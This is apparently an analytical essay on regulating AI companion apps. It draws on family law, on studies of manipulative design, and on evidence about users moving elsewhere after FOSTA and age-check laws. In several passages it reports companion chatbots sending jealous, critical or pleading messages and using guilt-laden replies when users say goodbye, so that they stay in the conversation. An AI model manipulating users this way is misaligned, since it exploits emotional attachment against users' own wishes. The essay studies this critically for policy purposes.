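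The European Union's AI Act might cover the worst cases. It bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Rauh and colleagues ask whether the dark patterns in companion apps count as such techniques. An extra minute and a half of conversation would not be enough harm for the ban to apply. A case would need evidence of how an app affects someone when it uses these techniques on them every night for a year.

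### Lessons from family law

Since 2022, a spouse in England and Wales has been able to obtain a divorce by stating that the marriage has broken down, without proving fault or getting the other spouse's consent. Users should likewise be able to delete a companion without having to give anyone a reason, especially the companion itself.

Divorce takes months, partly so that couples can reconsider and make arrangements for children and money. Cancelling a companion involves no such arrangements, so the payments and the messages can stop at once. But deleting the character can't be undone, so a company could keep the data for 30 days in case the user changes their mind, provided that it sends no messages in the meantime.

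English law also makes controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime when it is repeated and has a serious effect on the victim. This is a useful model because it lets a court consider a pattern of acts that might each look minor. Chen and Hiniker's participants described jealousy about a boyfriend, criticism of a dress, and constant demands for reassurance. A regulator who examined each message separately might not object to any of them.

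The comparison has limits. A human abuser knows what he is doing, whereas a chatbot may produce jealous messages because its model was trained on fiction or because a user wrote the character that way. A court would instead consider what the company knew about the messages and how it responded. Family law also imposes duties on both partners, but a user should have no duties to a companion.

### Adults who choose attachment

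Some adults want to be attached to a companion. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study paid $40 and thought it was worth it because talking to a companion that shared his experience of autism helped his mental health. Another felt less lonely on a trip because her companion invented a memory of the restaurant she was going to. Fraser and colleagues write that such relationships are not inherently unhealthy, and that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense one. An adult could fairly object to a law that made every companion cold because some people can't stop using theirs.

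A rule that protects users only once they have decided to leave answers most of this objection, because it does not affect the rest of the relationship. A companion could still be affectionate, remember birthdays and say that it had enjoyed the evening. Even with such a rule, some people would like a companion to say that it will miss them, and a farewell that one person finds warm may make another feel guilty.

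How hard it is to identify manipulative design depends on how narrow the question is. Rauh and colleagues let their annotators record any design that seemed manipulative but fitted no existing category. The annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 cases, twice their usual rate. One disagreement was over a character that expressed gratitude after a purchase. De Freitas and colleagues asked only whether a single reply to a goodbye used one of six tactics, and their two coders agreed almost perfectly. The coders had helped to write the categories, so outsiders would probably agree less often. Still, a rule about replies to a goodbye looks much easier to apply than a general ban on emotional manipulation.

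A company could test a borderline message, such as "I'll miss you", by randomly showing it to some departing users and a plain farewell to others, then asking them all the next day whether they had left when they wanted to. If users who saw "I'll miss you" stayed longer but were equally satisfied with when they left, the message would look like warmth. If more of them wished they had left sooner, the company would have good reason to drop it. Adults could still choose a jealous or pleading character for role-play, as long as a button outside the story ended the conversation at once.

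## Where do users and firms go when rules are enforced?

After American authorities closed Backpage, the largest website for sex advertisements, most of the lost advertising reappeared on other sites, largely abroad, within seven months. Age-check laws for pornography reduced the time people spent on adult sites by only about 10%. Nobody seems to have measured how many users of AI companions switch services after a restriction, though many alternatives exist. A rule can still do good when some people get around it. Its effect depends on how many people stop, how many switch, and how much more dangerous the new service is.

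### Three ways out

The simplest way for users to avoid a rule is to switch to a service that doesn't comply with it. A company can also register and keep its servers in another jurisdiction, and a user can appear to be in one by connecting through a VPN. Users can also download an open-weight model, which its developer has made available to anyone, and run it on their own computers.

| Route | What researchers can count | What the count misses |
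|---|---|---|
| A less compliant service | Visits, posts or advertisements on services that ignore the rule | Growth that would have happened anyway |
| Another jurisdiction | Company addresses, server locations, VPN use | People's other reasons for using a VPN |
| The user's own machine | Model downloads, answers to surveys | How often people use a model after downloading it, and for what |

A foreign site that ignores American law belongs in both of the first two rows. These counts mean little without figures from a place where the rule did not change. That comparison is especially important for AI companions, because their number was growing quickly before most of the laws existed.

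### Advertising after Backpage

FOSTA, the American law against online sex trafficking, removed legal immunity from websites that knowingly assisted trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its personals section on 23 March 2018, two days after Congress passed the bill. The Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law, so the seizure did not depend on the new law.

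*The Backpage.com Bust*, published by a US government commission (CSCE), cites a fall from about 2.75 million sex advertisements in March to 1 million in April. By November, the software company Marinus Analytics was reporting a rebound, according to *Online sex ads rebound, months after shutdown of Backpage* (Tarinelli, 2018). The April figure alone therefore cannot show whether the closures had a lasting effect.

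*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compares 153 American cities using Marinus's advertising data. Other sites grew most in the cities where sellers had relied most on Craigslist and Backpage, as we would expect if the closures caused the growth. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from the two sites had led to 0.73 new ones elsewhere, and the figure was still rising. More than three quarters of the increase went to offshore sites. Two of the remaining sites also moved their registered addresses out of the United States that year, one to Paris and the other to Britain.

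Switching was easy because the remaining sites looked much like the old ones and nearly all appeared in Google's first twenty results when someone searched for a replacement.

The closures also affected people outside the United States. RNZ's *How the FBI has disrupted NZ's sex work industry* (2018) describes a woman in Wellington who advertised on New Zealand Cracker, which the FBI shut down too. Her work was legal in New Zealand, but her enquiries fell from at least five a day to about two a week. American law had this effect abroad even though it could do little about foreign sites that served Americans.

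### Sex workers' safety and police investigations

Critics of FOSTA expected more violence because sex workers would lose the sites where they advertised and checked clients. Zeng and colleagues tested for this and estimated 1.6% fewer killings of women, 2% more reported rapes, 2.5% fewer trafficking cases and 5.7% more prostitution arrests, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

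The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022) that these figures omit men who sell sex and other physical, psychological and financial harms that sex workers experienced. The crime figures also cover the whole population, so an increase in violence against sex workers alone could be too small to notice.

Blunt and Wolf (2020), in *Erased*, surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 who worked on the street. In the online group, 72.5% reported more economic instability since April 2018, and 81% had difficulty advertising. Some tools for checking clients had disappeared. The street workers did not feel the same immediate effects. Blunt and Wolf conclude that the changes exposed sex workers to more violence, but a survey without a comparison group can't establish that. The survey is better evidence about advertising and income, which respondents could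 observe for themselves.

FOSTA's supporters also have some evidence. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an unpublished draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, examined prices on sites where clients review sex workers. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17% compared with older groups. The researchers infer that fewer minors were being sold, since a shortage raises prices. However, the sites never list anyone as under 18, so the researchers had to work out which of the people listed might be minors. Prices could also have risen because young adults left the trade.

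The effect on the police is clearer. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, cites a 2019 FBI document in which the bureau reported being significantly less able to find trafficking victims and perpetrators after Backpage closed. Investigators knew the site well, and it generally answered their legal requests, whereas a request through a foreign government could take months or years. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's provision for aggravated offences, partly because they had already succeeded with older charges such as money laundering.

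Backpage was a flawed partner for police. A Senate investigation accused it of deleting words such as "teen" and "lolita" from advertisements before publishing them, which hid signs that the person for sale was a child. Closing the site stopped that practice but scattered the evidence across other sites. Police could face a similar problem with AI companions if users left a company that keeps records and answers court orders for one that does neither.

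### Did Craigslist reduce killings of women?

Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different American cities at different times between 2002 and 2009. In *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024) used these dates to estimate that the section probably reduced killings of women by 12 to 18% and reported rapes by 7 to 9%. They suggest that sex workers moved indoors, checked clients more carefully and found suitable ones more easily.

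*Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019) criticized earlier drafts of the study. Two of its criticisms are now weaker. The first was that the study had not been peer reviewed, but it since has been. The second was that homicide was falling across the country anyway, but a national fall would not by itself produce the result, because the study compares cities that got the section at different times.

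Their objection about the size of the effect is much harder to answer. They cite an estimate that only 2.7% of female homicide victims in the United States are involved in the sex trade. If that is right, preventing all of those deaths would reduce the total by only 2.7%. For sex workers alone to account for a 12% fall, their share would have to be more than four times as large. The true share might be that high, because police often don't record that a victim sold sex, but nobody has shown that the undercount is so severe. The estimated fall has also changed, from 17.4% in the 2017 draft to 10% in 2019 and then to the published range.

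*Negotiated Safety?* also associates Backpage with fewer killings of women, but a second association doesn't explain how the effect could be so large. The Craigslist finding is rated disputed on the scale used for the other studies. The lack of change after the 2018 closures doesn't refute it, because sex workers who moved to a similar site could still screen clients there.

### Searches and traffic after age-check laws

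In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornographic websites to check ages, and many other states followed. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states with these laws to weighted mixes of other states. The researchers registered their method in advance and repeated the analysis with many reasonable variations, so they are less likely to have picked a convenient result.

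*Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, a summary of the research, reports that searches for the largest site that complied with age-verification laws fell substantially. Biometric Update's *Age assurance laws influence search* reports that searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. In most of these states, the largest compliant site, Pornhub, complied by blocking all visitors instead of checking their ages. It did check ages in Louisiana, where many residents have a state digital wallet that makes this fairly easy, but its traffic there reportedly still fell by 80%.

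Searches don't show how long people spend on a site. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* follows individuals' browsing in a study of laws in 25 states. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, this is what happened after the restrictions:

| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed on sites that had never restricted access |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites through a VPN |
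| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones |
| 10 | Stopped |

Half of the viewing was therefore unaffected, and people found ways to keep 40 of the 50 hours that were affected. The search data had made VPNs look less important than switching sites, probably because someone needs to search for a VPN only once but may search for a pornographic site every day.

Britain has required age checks for pornography since 25 July 2025, and VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's British download chart within days. We can't tell from a chart position how many hours of viewing moved to VPNs, or whether the people using them were adults protecting their privacy or teenagers avoiding the check.

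The American studies have a similar gap. The laws are meant to protect minors, but Google's figures don't give searchers' ages, and the 10% reduction is for users in general. The laws could work better on children than these figures suggest, because a child without a bank card may find it harder than an adult to get a paid VPN. They could also work worse, if teenagers are quicker than adults to find a free way round them. To find out, researchers would have to ask teenagers, or track the browsing of families who agree to it.

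### Where AI companion users can go

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's deepfake study is still the nearest measurement for AI, but they could not fully separate displacement from other growth. For companions, the only evidence is reports of banned users looking for looser platforms and individual accounts from people who rebuilt a character elsewhere. The state laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 give researchers a chance to collect better evidence. They could use a browsing panel like the one in the pornography research to follow the same users before and after that date, in states with and without new rules. The panel would also have to record visits to general assistants, or researchers would mistake someone who switched from Replika to ChatGPT for someone who had quit.

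Users and firms may not need to move to another jurisdiction, because many companion apps are already foreign to most of their users. Some apps' terms of service apply a foreign country's law to disputes. This can discourage customers from seeking refunds, although it doesn't stop regulators from applying their own law, and European consumers generally keep the basic protections of the country where they live. A judgment against a company with no local office or assets may also be impossible to collect.

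The third route is becoming easier, because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Models at that level usually need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who run a model at home have to use a weaker one. That may be good enough, because a companion doesn't have to be good at mathematics, and a skilled hobbyist can make an open-weight model warmer the way Kirk and colleagues did for their trial.

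A companion that runs on the user's own machine is not clearly more dangerous than an app. No company profits from keeping the user in the conversation, reads the chats, or removes the character without warning. But nobody checks the user's age, and the software may not direct a suicidal user to help. It could well be the better product for an adult who mainly wants privacy and permanence, but it could be much worse for a thirteen-year-old. Setting it up still takes more skill and better equipment than opening a website.

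### How much displacement cancels a rule's benefit?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion app has 6,000 users and that 120 of them (20 in every 1,000) suffer serious harm in a year. A new rule then leads some users to move to a service that is twice as harmful. The table shows how many would have to move for the rule to leave total harm unchanged.

| Rule | Users who move | Harmed on the new service | Harmed among the rest | Total |
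|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Closes the app, and the rest stop using companions | 3,000 (50%) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Halves the rate of harm on the app | 2,000 (33%) | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Cuts the rate of harm by a fifth | 1,000 (17%) | 40 | 80 | 120 |

In general, if a rule removes a share *r* of the harm on the original service, and users who leave move to a service *k* times as harmful as the original was before the rule, total harm is unchanged when the share of users who leave is *r* / (*r* + *k* − 1). For example, if the new service is three times as harmful, a rule that halves harm on the original service increases total harm when more than a fifth of users leave.

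Less displacement is enough to cancel the benefit of a rule that prevents little harm, but such a rule will usually cause less displacement too. The safest rules prevent a lot of harm while annoying few users. Banning companions from pleading when someone says goodbye should drive almost nobody away, since clingy replies made people in the experiments want to quit. Requiring every adult to show a passport might drive away a great many users.

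In the pornography figures, the net effect on harm depends on how harmful the unrestricted sites are compared with the restricted ones. Of the 50 hours originally spent on restricted sites, 30 continued as before, 10 moved to unrestricted sites and 10 stopped. If an hour on an unrestricted site were twice as harmful, the extra harm from the hours that moved would cancel the benefit of the hours that stopped, and the laws would have had no net benefit. If the two kinds of site were equally harmful, harm from the original 50 hours would have fallen by a fifth. Nobody has measured the relative harm.

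People can also move to something safer. Cunningham and Shah describe research by Gertler and Shah on infections among sex workers in Ecuador, where street work was riskier than brothel work. Stricter policing of the street moved some women into brothels and reduced infections. Stricter policing of brothels could do the opposite, by pushing women without a health certificate onto the street. The same reasoning applies to companion software, although the infection figures do not. If regulators start with the most dangerous services, the users who leave will probably move to safer ones, but if they start with the largest and most careful companies because those are the easiest to find, they risk pushing users to more dangerous services.

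### Payments, app stores and hosting

A government that can't reach a foreign provider may still be able to reach the businesses it depends on. *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022), which argues for closing many more sex advertising sites, names web hosts, domain registrars and payment processors among the companies that keep them running. AI companions rely on a similar set of suppliers:

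| Business | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| App store | New installations and updates of a phone app | Websites |
| Card network | Subscriptions and other card payments | Free services, cryptocurrency |
| Hosting company or model supplier | Use of its own servers or model | Providers that switch to a foreign host or an open-weight model |
| Internet provider | Ordinary access to a foreign site | VPNs |

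None of them can remove a model that a user has already downloaded.

App stores are probably the best place to start enforcing the rules. Removing an app makes it harder for casual users to find, which matters for children, who may never look for a fringe website they haven't come across by accident.

Card payments are more important to a companion app than they were to Backpage. Someone selling sex can buy an advertisement with a gift card, whereas a companion app depends on thousands of subscriptions that renew every month. GAO cites a description of the "financial gymnastics" Backpage performed to keep accepting cards, which included constantly applying for new merchant accounts and spreading payments among them. This took expertise that a small provider may not be able to afford. But an app that makes money from advertisements or selling data can survive without cards.

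Zeng and colleagues suggest having internet providers block illegal sites, because this can reach many foreign sites at once. They cite research on film piracy in which closing one or two sites only moved the audience elsewhere, while wider disruption led some people to pay for legal copies. Goldman rejects blocking for sex advertising, predicting that it would scatter the advertisements again and bring all the usual problems of blocking. AI companions may be closer to film piracy than to sex advertising. Blocked users could switch to a lawful companion, as film pirates can switch to a lawful service, but buyers of sex in most of the United States have no lawful seller. Blocking would still do little to stop the VPN users who accounted for 30 of the 50 restricted hours.

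Payment companies already put pressure on AI services without government orders. Civitai, a platform for AI-generated content, lost its card payments in May 2025 because its processor was unwilling to serve an AI site that allowed sexual material, 404 Media reported. That month Civitai also banned content that imitates real people, which it attributed partly to new laws. Many people would welcome the ban, but the loss of card payments affected every paying customer, including those who had made nothing sexual or had made only lawful images of invented adults.

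OnlyFans had a similar experience with its human performers in 2021, when it announced a ban on sexually explicit content and dropped it within a week. According to *Sex Sells, But Not Online* in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, the company blamed banks that were worried about their reputations. No legislature had ordered the ban, but for a few days thousands of people expected to lose their income.

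In *The Future of Sex Work*, Bleier Wilp (2026) calls this "private, extraterritorial regulation" and argues that it increasingly overrides national law. A company fined by a regulator can normally demand reasons and appeal to a court, but a company or individual that loses a payment account may be able to do neither. A third of the online group in Blunt and Wolf's survey had been removed by a payment processor, and one person never recovered a balance of $500. A few firms can also impose one standard on countries that have chosen different laws.

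This objection is strong against informal pressure but much weaker against a public order. Since 2006, American law has required payment companies to have procedures for blocking unlawful online gambling. A legislature could similarly let a regulator order payment companies to block a companion service that ignores the rules, provided that the order names the service, gives public reasons and allows a quick appeal. Payment companies would then have less excuse to cut off lawful services for fear of embarrassment. The order should also require notice to subscribers, because they could otherwise lose a companion when a payment fails, without knowing why.
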